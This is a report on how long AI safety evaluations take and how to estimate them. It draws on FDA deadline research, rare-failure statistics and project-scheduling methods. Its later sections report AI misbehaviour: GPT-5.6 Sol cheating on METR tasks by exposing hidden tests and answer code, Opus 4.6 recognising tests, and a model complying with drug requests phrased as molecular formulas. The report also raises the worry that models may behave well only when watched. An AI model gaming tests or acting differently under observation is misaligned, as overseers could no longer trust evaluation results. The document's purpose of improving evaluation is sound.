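Mäntylä and his colleagues recommend moderate time pressure for limited periods, on tasks that are well structured and straightforward. Running a familiar set of automated tests on a new checkpoint fits that description, but working out why a model behaved strangely in 3 of 400 runs does not. Evaluators usually drop this kind of investigation first when time is short, because no one can say in advance that it will find anything.

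### Drugs approved just before a deadline

The closest comparison for evidence about dangers that appear only after a release comes from medicine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a new drug, and before 1992 it had no deadline. A law passed that year let it collect fees from drug companies and hire more reviewers, in return for faster decisions. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* reports that by 2008 the agency was promising to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for priority drugs. No law required it to meet those deadlines, but missing them could put its fees at risk.

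In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. They reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that the first group ran into more safety problems once patients were taking them. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, repeated the comparison with a longer run of data. The table gives the odds of each event for drugs approved just before a deadline, as a multiple of the odds for the others, with 95% ranges. (The ranges for 2012 are calculations from the standard errors.)

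| What happened later | 2008 article | 2012 follow-up |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawn for safety reasons | 5.5 (1.3 to 27.8) | 6.9 (1.5 to 32) |
| New black-box warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 (1.2 to 20.5) | 3.3 (1.2 to 8.7) |
| At least one dosage form discontinued | 3.3 (1.5 to 7.5) | 1.5 (0.8 to 2.9) |

If 2% of other drugs were withdrawn, for example, an odds ratio of 5.5 would mean that about 10% of drugs approved just before a deadline were withdrawn. Withdrawals are rare, so the ranges around the estimates are very wide, and the true increase in the odds of withdrawal could be anywhere from modest to huge.

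The evidence that deadlines changed the timing of decisions is much firmer. After the FDA got a six-month deadline for priority drugs, approvals became about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth, and fell sharply by the eighth. Before the law, there were fewer approvals in the sixth month than in the fourth or eighth. For standard drugs, approvals peaked in month 12 when the deadline was 12 months, and in month 10 after the deadline changed to 10 months. This would be hard to explain by anything but the deadline.

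Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the damage happened at the end of the review, when officials settle the wording of a drug's label and consult outside advisers. FDA staff told government inspectors in 2003 that deadlines made them rush to finish the labels. Drugs that the FDA reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. Drugs approved just before a deadline may have been even less likely to go before one, but that difference was significant in only one of two analyses.

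Clark Nardinelli and other FDA officials disputed the findings almost immediately, saying in a 2008 letter to the journal that the data contained errors. Carpenter and his co-authors corrected the data but maintained that the link between deadlines and safety problems was real. In *Time Enough for Safety*, Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli later said that the 2012 follow-up also contained clear errors and left out obvious alternative explanations. They said that with clean data the relationship was "neither robust nor statistically significant".

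Nardinelli was defending his own agency's record, which is a reason for caution, but the objection about alternative explanations is serious. Drugs were not randomly assigned to be approved in the last two months before the deadline. An easy case may be approved early while one with worrying trial results takes until the deadline, in which case the drugs approved late would have had more safety problems however fast the review was. Carpenter and colleagues tried to address this by comparing drugs that were similar in other respects, such as their novelty and the experience of the company making them. That method can account only for differences that appear in the data, which do not include a reviewer's private doubts about a drug.

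A later medical analysis, which covered biological treatments as well as drugs, supports both sides. Safety events were 1.9 times as frequent for treatments approved close to a deadline (95% range 1.19 to 3.05), but less than half as frequent for treatments that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days. If haste alone caused the problems, the treatments reviewed quickly should have had more of them. The FDA probably finished quickly mostly when treatments were straightforward, which is the sort of difference between cases that Schick and colleagues had in mind.

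Deadlines unrelated to any particular drug make a better test. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the end of each month and just before national holidays, although no rule requires it. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.64% of approvals came in December, more than twice the share expected if they were spread evenly over the year. Drugs approved before these informal deadlines had significantly more adverse effects, including hospitalisations and deaths, and the pattern was strongest for the most rushed approvals.

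There is no obvious reason why dangerous drugs would tend to be ready at the end of a month. Companies may time some applications to get decisions before the end of the year, which would make other explanations possible. Still, this is the best evidence here that hurrying to meet a date can make a safety decision worse, and it doesn't depend on the disputed FDA data about official deadlines. It also shows that this can happen even when people choose the date themselves and face no formal penalty for missing it.

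### How far does the comparison with drugs go?

In both drug reviews and AI releases, experts judge whether a product is safe before the public gets it, outside advice comes near the end, and some of the harm may appear only years later. Carpenter and colleagues point out that anyone can see when an agency misses a deadline, while the harm from a poor decision is uncertain and emerges slowly. The same is true for a manager deciding whether to postpone a model.

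The differences are just as important:

| | Drug review at the FDA | Release of an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the date | Congress and the FDA, for whole classes of drugs | Usually the developer, for one model |
| Who has to meet it | A regulator that doesn't sell the drug | The company that sells the model |
| What the deadline squeezes | The review of trials that are already over | The tests themselves |
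| Does the product change meanwhile? | No | Often |
| Time allowed | 6 to 12 months | Often a few weeks or less for outside evaluators |

The FDA can't move its deadline, but it can reject a drug without losing sales. An AI developer can move its release date whenever it likes, so it could avoid the problems of a fixed deadline more easily than the FDA can. But it loses money with each delay, and usually no independent body has to approve the release. We can't tell from the drug studies which of these effects is stronger, because no drug company in them was deciding whether its own product was safe enough to sell.

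The third row is a reason to think a deadline could do more harm in AI than in medicine. A drug company finishes its trials before the FDA's review period begins, so even a hurried reviewer has all the results. When a launch date cuts an AI evaluation from three weeks to one, some of the results are never produced. But developers can often restrict a faulty model within hours, which makes some mistakes less harmful than they are in medicine. This doesn't apply to releasing downloadable weights, or to a failure that does its damage in a single day.

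Accident inquiries can sometimes trace how a deadline affected a series of decisions. The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing seven astronauts, after a piece of foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that pressure to complete a stage of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004 had influenced how managers treated the danger from foam. NASA had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to the date. After foam came off during a flight in October 2002, managers let shuttle flights continue while engineers were still studying the problem. During *Columbia*'s last flight, managers worried that the foam strike might delay later missions. The board investigated only because there had been a disaster, so its findings can't show how often schedule pressure does no harm. But it could read NASA's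 internal messages and question the managers who wrote them, which outsiders have rarely been able to do at an AI company.

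## Why is evaluation harder to schedule than building software?

Most research on estimates and deadlines comes from software projects, where the team can usually tell when a feature is finished. If a programmer adds a button that exports a report, she can press it and see whether the report comes out. Evaluators who search for unknown failures have no such check. If they find nothing new for a week, they can't tell whether the model has no failures left or they haven't tried the right prompt.

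Anthropic ran a search of this kind on Claude Opus 4.6. Its staff launched 20 AI agents at once to look for misbehaviour, pooled their findings in one file, had a model propose 20 new directions, and sent out 20 more agents. They repeated this about fifty times. Among other things, the agents confirmed that Opus 4.6 refused ordinary requests to make controlled drugs but sometimes complied when the request used molecular formulas. The staff could equally have stopped after forty rounds or gone on to eighty. Developers have to decide how long to run such a search, although statistics can help them.

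### What a clean result allows

Suppose evaluators run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the model fails at a rate *p*, the chance of that result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The evaluators can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/*n*. The Canadian statistician Hanley explained this rule to doctors in 1983, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends it to surgeons, who might otherwise assume that an operation is safe because it hasn't yet gone wrong.

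| Clean trials | Highest failure rate still plausible | Failures a day at a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Showing that a model's failure rate is ten times lower takes ten times as many trials. If a person spends five minutes reading each transcript, 3,000 trials take 250 hours, or more than six working weeks. Nobody can estimate how long the testing will take until someone decides what failure rate is acceptable.

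These are worst cases, and the true rate may be zero. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback warn that a cautious bound can backfire when people use it in later calculations, and they recommend using everything already known. If a nearly identical model has handled a hundred million requests without a certain failure, 3,000 trials of its successor without that failure are no reason to plan for 1,000 failures a day, but a model with new abilities has no such record.

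The rule also assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use. Anthropic's main automated audit of Opus 4.6 made about 100,000 queries, but they came from roughly 770 scenarios, each investigated three times. If the queries are treated as independent, the rule gives an upper bound of about 1 in 33,000 queries for a failure that never appeared. But if the failure depends mainly on the scenario, there are only about 770 independent trials, and as many as 1 scenario in 257 could still trigger it. Anthropic concedes that an audit of this size is "guaranteed to miss some very rare failures".

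Evaluators can run many trials without finding a problem and still miss one that appears only in situations they didn't test. In a small pilot, Anthropic let Opus 4.6 operate a simulated desktop computer with a spreadsheet program, and found kinds of misuse that were absent or much rarer in text-only tests. Opus 4.5, which the company had released more than two months earlier, behaved much the same way in the same setting. More text-only trials of Opus 4.5 might never have revealed the problem.

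### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

Evaluators can also estimate how likely they are to find something new if they continue. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme did this for software testing with the Good-Turing estimate. He compared a tester to an ecologist who counts species in a forest and wants to know how many are still unseen.

Suppose evaluators read 1,000 transcripts, sort the failures into kinds, and find 12 kinds that occurred exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next transcript shows a new kind is 12 divided by 1,000, or 1.2%. If the evaluators shuffled the transcripts and read them again, the last one would show a new kind only if that kind appeared in no other transcript, which is true of 12 of the 1,000.

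At that rate, another 100 transcripts have about a 70% chance of showing at least one new kind of failure, which is a good reason to continue. If only one kind had occurred exactly once, the chance would be about 10%. Testers who have found no errors can still use the method if they sort all the program's behaviour into kinds. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate then gives an upper limit on the chance that the next test exposes an error. It is an upper limit because an error would be a new kind of behaviour, but most new kinds aren't errors.

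The estimate doesn't measure how serious the next new kind of failure will be, which could be a rude reply or working instructions for a weapon. The estimate also depends on how finely evaluators sort failures, because splitting them into more kinds produces more kinds that occur only once. And it assumes that the next transcripts come from the same source as the earlier ones, but a good red teamer changes approach after each discovery.

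When evaluators already know which danger to test for, a small test can sometimes predict what a larger one would find. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that is refused in one test might get a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure this probability for every prompt in a test set and look at the prompts most likely to get a dangerous answer.

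They found that the worst probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. Its logarithm shrinks in size by roughly the same proportion each time the number of prompts goes up tenfold. In this example with invented numbers, it shrinks by a quarter:

| Number of prompts | Logarithm of the worst probability | Worst probability | How obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −9.21 | 0.01% | Measured |
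| 1,000 | −6.91 | 0.1% | Measured |
| 10,000 | −5.18 | 0.56% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −3.89 | 2.1% | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemicals and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes they tried, 72% of forecasts came that close, and about a third were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, since a forecast of 1% falls within it whether the true value is 0.1% or 10%.

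The method has other limits:

- It relies on only the ten worst prompts in the test, so a few unusual ones can shift the forecast.
- Jones and colleagues never forecast further than a thousandfold increase in prompts, whereas people send deployed models billions of requests a day.
- They assumed that later prompts would come from the same source as the test prompts. Real attackers adapt to the model's answers.

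Evaluation is much quicker for evaluators who can see the probabilities that the model assigns to its words. Others have to sample many answers to each prompt. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million in total. Charnock and colleagues point out that outside evaluators can often see only the answers.

### Testing, fixing and testing again

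Evaluation also takes longer when it finds a problem, because somebody has to fix the problem and the evaluators have to test the fix. Suppose a round of tests takes five working days, a fix takes another five, and each round has a 50% chance of finding a problem serious enough to block the release. A model that passes the first round needs five days, and each failed round adds ten.

| Round in which the model passes | Working days needed | Chance of having finished by then |
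|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 50% |
| 2 | 15 | 75% |
| 3 | 25 | 88% |
| 4 | 35 | 94% |
| 5 | 45 | 97% |

The average is 15 days. If a manager adds a third to that, the average overrun in surveys of software projects, the plan allows 20 days, which is also the example in the European Code. The company would still miss the deadline one time in four. The extra five days don't help, because no model in this example finishes between day 15 and day 25. For a 95% chance of finishing on time, the company would have to allow 45 days, nine times as long as a single round of tests.

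The result depends heavily on the chance that a round of tests finds a blocking problem, which nobody knows before seeing the model. If the chance is 30%, the average falls to about nine days, and 25 days are enough for 95% confidence. If it is 70%, the average is 28 days, and the company needs 85 for the same confidence. Faster tests help only partly, because the fixes take as long as before. With the original 50% chance, the company would still need 32.5 days if each round of tests took two and a half days instead of five.

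In practice, engineers can start on a fix before the round ends, and later rounds may find fewer problems as the model improves. But a fix can also cause a new problem. Long delays are still possible either way, but a team that has just seen two models pass in their first round may come to think that evaluation takes a week.

### When the model and the tests change

Programmers who edit one part of a program can often tell which tests they need to repeat. But further training can alter a model's behaviour anywhere, so evaluators can't easily tell which earlier results still hold. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. An early snapshot also occasionally referred to instructions from Jones Foods, a fictional company in a published safety experiment. Anthropic did nothing aimed at removing the Jones Foods references, yet they became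 much rarer by the final version, so an evaluator could have spent a week investigating a problem that would mostly go away anyway.

Other behaviour may appear just as late. When OpenAI told METR that a bug might have affected the last checkpoint of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR re-collected nearly all the results in its report.

Elicitation has no obvious end, because evaluators can never be sure that they have found the best way to get a model to perform. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated*, a post on the forum LessWrong about Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, describes a task scored by how much the model could speed something up. The threshold was 100-fold, and Anthropic associated a 300-fold speed-up with about 40 hours of expert work. Opus 4.6 achieved 427-fold with one experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work), but a different scaffold might have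 achieved more.

More elicitation can also fail to produce a clear result. METR tried GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with the scaffold from Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and estimated a time horizon of less than an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes on METR's usual scaffold. METR suspects that OpenAI designed the Codex scaffold for a different kind of work. METR never finished the comparison because it couldn't run both scaffolds on the same tasks.

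The tests can be faulty. METR's staff read many of the failed runs of an earlier checkpoint and found that some tasks were ambiguous or required tools the model didn't have. Leaving out seven such tasks raised the time horizon to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR notes that this correction is biased because staff looked for faults only in tasks the model had failed. Checking the successes too would have taken longer, and nobody knows how many tasks are faulty until someone has read the runs.

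### Three answers for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR had much more trouble with cheating when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a version without the usual restrictions, and access to the model's written reasoning. METR then ran its standard set of software tasks.

Sol cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. In some tasks it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed the secret tests METR would use for scoring. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR could treat these runs in three ways, and got a completely different time horizon from each:

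| Treatment of the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

The top of the middle range is more than five years of full-time work. Counting the cheating runs as successes raised the estimate for Sol at least 24-fold, compared with less than half for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Leaving those runs out didn't help, because METR then had no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

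METR said that none of the three numbers was a robust measurement. It still assessed the risk, using other test scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI ability, and judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and could not fully automate AI research.

Running the same tasks for another week would only have produced more runs with the same problem. METR thinks the wording of the tasks and the prompts in its scaffold may affect how often a model cheats, so it might have had to rewrite both and start again. It could not have scheduled that work beforehand, because it didn't know how much Sol would cheat.

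METR also described a problem that a longer evaluation period would not solve. It found Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI's monitoring had caught it and OpenAI had told METR about incidents inside the company. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that the model had learned to avoid being caught. METR says a traditional evaluation before release cannot rule that out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

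### Why Apollo gave no verdict on Claude Opus 4.6

Apollo Research had a different problem with Claude Opus 4.6, which it first received 12 days before the release. In a statement written with Anthropic for the system card, Apollo said its preliminary tests had found no egregious misalignment. But the model often remarked that it might be in a test.

Good behaviour is weak evidence of alignment if the model thinks it is being tested. Apollo concluded that it couldn't learn much more without substantial further experiments, which would take significant time to develop. It therefore decided not to give a formal assessment, and said that nobody should treat its testing as evidence for or against the model's alignment.

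AISI had three working days with the same model and did report results. It found no case in which Opus 4.6 sabotaged safety research. The model mentioned being evaluated in 2.3% of interactions, compared with about 11% for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. This appears to conflict with what Apollo saw, but the two organisations used different tests. Although Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested less often in AISI's tests, it was better at recognising a test. When AISI showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80% of the time, compared with 72% for Opus 4.5.

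AISI warned that the model might sabotage research extremely rarely, or only when it was confident that nobody would notice, and that it might act differently outside a test. AISI's choice to report its findings with this warning and Apollo's choice not to report a result are both defensible. AISI gave Anthropic findings it could use in its decision, while Apollo prevented anyone from citing a short, inconclusive test as reassurance.

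Apollo couldn't have scheduled the new experiments before it had access to the model, because the model's behaviour made them necessary. It didn't publish an estimate of how long they would take, so we can't tell whether the 20 business days in the European example would have been enough.

Realistic tests are slow to prepare. The scenarios in Anthropic's audit took many person-days of brainstorming. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic also gave the AI model that runs the audit some transcripts of real high-stakes work inside the company, so it could create scenarios nearly indistinguishable from real use. When a new model is better at recognising tests, some of the old scenarios become less useful, and the preparation has to start again.

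### Trials with people

Some questions about danger require human participants. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to the steps for making a virus. The study found no significant difference in how many people completed the main sequence of tasks, though AI may have helped modestly with individual steps.

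The trial ran from 26 June to 22 August 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Before it started, the researchers needed an ethics board's approval, a registered plan, a laboratory with the right safety rating, and 153 volunteers who were free all summer and had almost no laboratory experience. The volunteers then needed safety training. Extra computing power wouldn't have shortened the trial, because one task was to keep human cells alive through three rounds of growth and transfer, and cells take days to grow.

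AI developers released new models before the trial's results were available. OpenAI released GPT-5 in the seventh week, and the researchers gave it to the participants who were using AI. They added Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five days. Their paper is dated 18 February 2026, almost six months after the last session and 13 days after Anthropic released Opus 4.6. The trial was useful for judging AI in general, but its results came too late to inform the release of any model used in it.

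Hong and colleagues finished their trial on the planned day, but far fewer participants succeeded than they had expected. They had chosen the number of participants by assuming that 18.8% of people without AI and 40.4% of people with it would complete the main sequence. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12.0% and 27.0%. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

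On the second day, the researchers lowered the standard for moving on from the first task because so few people could measure liquids accurately enough. The researchers suggest that future trials may need larger pilots or more time. An evaluation can end on schedule without answering its question, and a project plan that records only dates won't show this.

### Isn't debugging just as open-ended?

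Debugging has no natural end either, because testing can't show that a large program has no bugs left. Böhme developed his comparison with ecology for ordinary software. Engineers usually stop when the money runs out, the release date arrives, or another week of testing seems unlikely to find enough new bugs to be worth it. Evaluation should therefore be compared with debugging, which makes it look less unusual. The rework loop, for example, would delay a banking app in the same way.

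Most programs give the same output whenever they receive the same input, so an engineer can reproduce a bug, fix it, and often confirm the fix with a single run. An AI model, however, may give a dangerous answer to the same prompt only once in 1,000 tries. By the 3/*n* rule, evaluators need about 3,000 runs without a dangerous answer before they can be 95% confident that a fix has brought the rate below 1 in 1,000.

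Software engineers also usually know what the correct output is, whereas METR couldn't settle on a score for Sol even with a complete set of results. An AI model may also behave better because it is being tested, which few other programs do.

These are differences of degree. Some software bugs appear only when two events happen in a rare order, and can be as hard to reproduce as a model's failures. People who test network security also face attackers who adapt. A company estimating how long its evaluations might take would learn more from its records of debugging and security testing than from its records of writing new features.

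### Which tasks can a team predict?

Part of an evaluation resembles routine software work and part resembles research, and a single time estimate for the whole evaluation hides that difference.

| Type of task | Examples | What the team can say beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Predictable | Running an established automated suite on a new checkpoint; repeating a fixed set of known jailbreaks | How long it will take, within a narrow range |
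| Partly predictable | Fixing and retesting; reading suspicious transcripts; trials with people | How long each round, transcript or session takes, but not how many rounds or transcripts there will be, or whether a trial will give a clear answer |
| Open-ended | Searching for unknown failures; elicitation; designing tests that the model won't recognise | How much time the team intends to spend |

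Tasks can move from one row to another in the middle of an evaluation. METR had run its software tasks on many models and had good reason to treat them as routine, until Sol cheated and scoring the results became a research problem. Apollo began with tests it already had and found it needed to invent new ones. Both organizations could have accurately estimated how long the tests would take to run and still badly misjudged how long it would take to reach a conclusion.

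Managers who want firm dates may prefer the tasks in the top row for that reason. An automated suite takes a known amount of time and produces a score on the day it is due. But it can find only the failures that its designers thought to look for, so a plan with only predictable tasks would include no search for other failures.

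## How can a team estimate the length of an evaluation?

Most estimation methods assume that a team can list its tasks and tell when each one is finished, which is only partly true of evaluation. We can check these methods against the rework loop (each round of tests takes five days, and half the rounds fail, adding ten days each time) because we already know the correct estimate for it.

### PERT: three guesses for each task

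In the late 1950s the US Navy was developing missiles that submarines could fire, a programme with perhaps 5,000 steps to keep track of. The US Navy's *Program Evaluation Research Task Summary Report Phase 1* (1958) describes the planning method it devised, which became known as PERT:

1. The engineers who will do a task give an optimistic estimate of its length (*a*), a most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*b*).
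2. The expected length is (*a* + 4*m* + *b*)/6. The standard deviation, which measures the uncertainty, is (*b* − *a*)/6.
3. Planners map which tasks must wait for others, find the chain with the longest expected time, and add up the expected times and the variances (the squared standard deviations) along it.
4. They assume that the finishing date follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and read off the chance of meeting any given date.

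In the Navy's worked example, the final step was scheduled for week 82 but estimated for week 92. The method put the chance of meeting the schedule at 5%, and managers would learn this while they could still act on it.

Suppose the head of an evaluation team uses PERT on the rework loop. The best and most likely cases are both 5 days, and a reasonable worst case is 45 days, since only about 3% of evaluations take longer. The expected length is (5 + 20 + 45)/6, or 11.7 days, and the standard deviation is 6.7 days. If the lengths follow a bell curve, the evaluation has a 95% chance of finishing by day 23, which is 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

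| Confidence wanted | PERT's date | Real chance of finishing by then | Correct date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Day 12 | 50% | Day 5 |
| 75% | Day 17 | 75% | Day 15 |
| 90% | Day 21 | 75% | Day 35 |
| 95% | Day 23 | 75% | Day 45 |

PERT gives a date here that the company has a 75% chance of meeting, which is useful if the company accepts those odds but too risky if it wants to be almost certain.

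The Navy's planners assumed that a task has a single most likely length and that neither extreme is likely. But in the loop, the best case happens half the time, and the other possible finishing dates are ten days apart. Choosing a longer worst case doesn't fix the estimate. For PERT to give day 45 as the 95% date, the team would have to enter a worst case of 96 days, which would raise the expected length to 20 days when the true average is 15.

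PERT's 95% date would still be too early for many such loops added together, which is the case the bell curve is meant for, because PERT's expected length for each loop is also too short and this error grows with every loop. If ten loops ran one after another, PERT's 95% date would be day 152, but the real chance of finishing by then would be about 59%.

Parallel work also adds risk at the point where paths merge, according to PMI's *Project schedule risk analysis*. If three teams separately test a model's biology, cyber and alignment risks, and each has an 80% chance of finishing by day 15, the chance that all three finish by then is only 51%, assuming their delays are unrelated. PERT follows the longest path and ignores the others, so it would still give about 80%.

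PERT has been popular for decades, but *PERT 21* (Trietsch and Baker, 2011) found no evidence that anyone had successfully validated PERT's calculations on real projects.

The Navy's report warns that milestones with words like "evaluate" or "test" leave too much room for argument about when somebody has reached them. For an evaluation team, "read 3,000 transcripts and classify every failure" is a better milestone than "finish red teaming" because two people would agree on whether it had happened.

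### Simulating the loop

A simulation can follow the steps of the work instead of forcing the result into a bell curve. For the rework loop, a short program is enough:

1. Add five days for a round of tests.
2. Flip a simulated coin. If it lands on heads, the model passes, and the program records the total.
3. If it lands on tails, add five days for a fix and go back to the first step.
4. Repeat the whole evaluation 10,000 times and sort the totals.

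The 9,500th evaluation in the sorted list ends on day 45, so the team has a 95% chance of finishing by then. This loop is simple enough to work out by hand, but a simulation can also handle parallel teams, fixes of different lengths, or a model that becomes more likely to pass with each attempt.

The program can also account for uncertainty about how likely a round is to fail. Suppose the evaluators think the chance is equally likely to be 30%, 50% or 70%. The average is still 50%, but the 95% date moves from day 45 to day 55 because some of the simulated models are difficult ones that fail repeatedly. A team that enters only its best guess will therefore get a date that is too early.

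The program needs estimates of how long a round takes and how often a round fails. If those are guesses, the dates and percentages it produces are guesses too, however precise they look.

### Wideband Delphi and planning poker

A team can get better estimates by asking several people. In the Delphi method, developed at the RAND Corporation, experts give anonymous estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers, and revise their own over several rounds. According to The Shape of Code's *planning poker*, the method was first applied to software in 1970, and Barry Boehm is said to have created Wideband Delphi, a version in which the experts also meet and talk.

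Planning poker is a quicker descendant that the programmer James Grenning proposed in 2002. Tamrakar and Jørgensen, in *Does the Use of Fibonacci Numbers in Planning Poker Affect Effort Estimates?*, set out the usual steps:

1. Someone presents a task, and the group discusses it.
2. Each person privately chooses a card showing how many hours or days the task will take.
3. Everybody reveals their cards at the same moment.
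4. The people with the lowest and highest numbers explain their reasons.
5. The group chooses again until the numbers are close or stop changing.

Everyone reveals their cards at the same time so that a senior colleague can't anchor the others by speaking first. The explanations may be more useful than the final number. If four evaluators estimate that a cyber test will take three days and a fifth estimates ten, the fifth may be the only one who has had to rebuild the test's sandbox.

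Moløkken-Østvold and Haugen (2007), in *Combining Estimates With Planning Poker*, tried planning poker on half the tasks in a real software project, while individual developers estimated the other half. For the planning poker tasks, the group's estimates were less optimistic and more accurate than the average of its members' first guesses. However, Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold (2006), in *Know when to hold ‘em, know when to fold ‘em*, point out that most psychological studies find that discussion makes groups more optimistic.

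But the estimates that individuals made alone were just as accurate. In both halves, the typical task took exactly as long as estimated. The team had only four to six people and planned two weeks at a time, so these were small jobs that the developers knew well. The developers also spent longer on the planning poker tasks. Chuniversiteit's *Using planning poker for combining expert estimates in software projects*, a blog post on the study's journal version, reports a 100% difference in median time. The discussions may have turned up necessary work that individuals overlooked, or the group may have got harder tasks.

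A second case study is more relevant to evaluation because it separates familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. Haugen and Moløkken-Østvold, in *Planning Poker*, followed a British team through two releases estimated by ordinary discussion and two estimated with the cards. The table gives the median error as a share of the actual effort, with the number of tasks in brackets. Small tasks are those expected to take a pair of programmers less than two days.

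| Type of task | Ordinary discussion | Planning poker |
|---|---|---|
| Small and familiar | 42% (30) | 25% (21) |
| Large and familiar | 25% (14) | 0% (16) |
| Small and unfamiliar | 50% (4) | 80% (7) |
| Large and unfamiliar | 40% (3) | 58% (6) |

The results in the bottom two rows could be due to chance, since there were only 20 unfamiliar tasks in all. The team also had more experience by the time of the planning poker releases. But it would make sense if pooling knowledge helped only when someone in the group had relevant knowledge. Five evaluators who have never built a test that a model can't recognise as a test may agree on an estimate of six days, but their agreement is very weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

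The cards can also skew estimates. A typical pack runs 0, ½, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, 20, 40, 100, with few large numbers. Tamrakar and Jørgensen asked students to estimate the same job on different scales. The median estimate was 20 hours for those who could choose any whole number up to 40, and 8 hours for those with a scale like the one on the cards. Among professional teams the drop was smaller, at 26%, and it disappeared for the tasks they were most skilled at. An evaluation team estimating something new would do better to write its estimates on blank paper.

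### Reference class forecasting

Daniel Kahneman once worked with a group of academics and teachers on a new school curriculum in Israel. Each member wrote down an estimate of how long it would take, and these ranged from 18 to 30 months. Then someone asked the group's curriculum expert how similar teams had done. He realised that about 40% had never finished, and he couldn't think of one that had taken less than seven years. He hadn't thought of any of those teams when he gave his own optimistic estimate. The group carried on and finished eight years later.

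This was another example of the planning fallacy. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), Kahneman and Dan Lovallo distinguish the inside view, a forecast based on the project's own plan, from the outside view, a forecast based on how similar projects went. The story illustrates the outside view but doesn't prove that it works. Kahneman later wrote in McKinsey Quarterly that the accuracy of the outside view in this case was "surely a fluke", and that a well-chosen set of past cases gives only a rough estimate.

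Flyvbjerg (2006), in *From Nobel Prize to project management*, turns the outside view into a procedure called reference class forecasting. The planner finds a group of similar finished projects, works out how far their results differed from their estimates, and adjusts the new estimate to match. Flyvbjerg's figures for the British government, based on 172 road projects and 46 rail projects, show how much to add to a budget:

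| Acceptable risk of going over budget | Add for a road | Add for a railway |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 40% |
| 20% | 32% | 57% |
| 10% | 45% | 68% |

The method's first practical use was in a review of a planned tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters expected it to cost £320 million, including an allowance for optimism. The reviewers took the basic estimate of £255 million, added 57%, and concluded that the city would need £400 million for an 80% chance of staying within budget. Flyvbjerg was writing before the line was finished, so the case illustrates the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

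The British guidance lacked good data on IT projects, so it advised planners only to add between 10% and 200% to their estimates, with no probabilities attached. An evaluation team that used this range would turn a 15-day estimate into a range of 16.5 to 45 days. Flyvbjerg accepts that a reference class is harder to choose when the technology is new, and that past cases may not include the most extreme outcomes.

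### Simulation from past estimates

A team that has kept its past estimates can combine the outside view with simulation. Joel on Software's *Evidence Based Scheduling* (2007) recommends dividing each past estimate by the time the task actually took. Someone who estimated six days and took ten gets a ratio of 0.6. To forecast a new project, a program divides each task's estimate by a ratio picked at random from the estimator's record, adds up the results, and repeats this 100 times. If 90 of the simulated projects finish by 1 December, the estimated chance of finishing by then is 90%.

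The method gives newcomers an invented poor record, with a wide range of ratios, until they have finished about six real tasks. *Evidence-Based Scheduling* describes a computerised version that does the same for anyone whose record is too short. The equivalent for evaluation would be to assume a poor record for any type of test the team has never run, however experienced its members are.

Trietsch and Baker argue that tasks in the same project tend to run late together. Picking a separate ratio for every task doesn't account for this, because it treats delays as unrelated, so slow tasks tend to cancel out quick ones. Their simulation therefore varies the speed of the whole project as well as the length of each task. Evaluation tasks seem likely to run late together too. For example, if a model often suspects it is being tested, many of the alignment tests will take longer to interpret.

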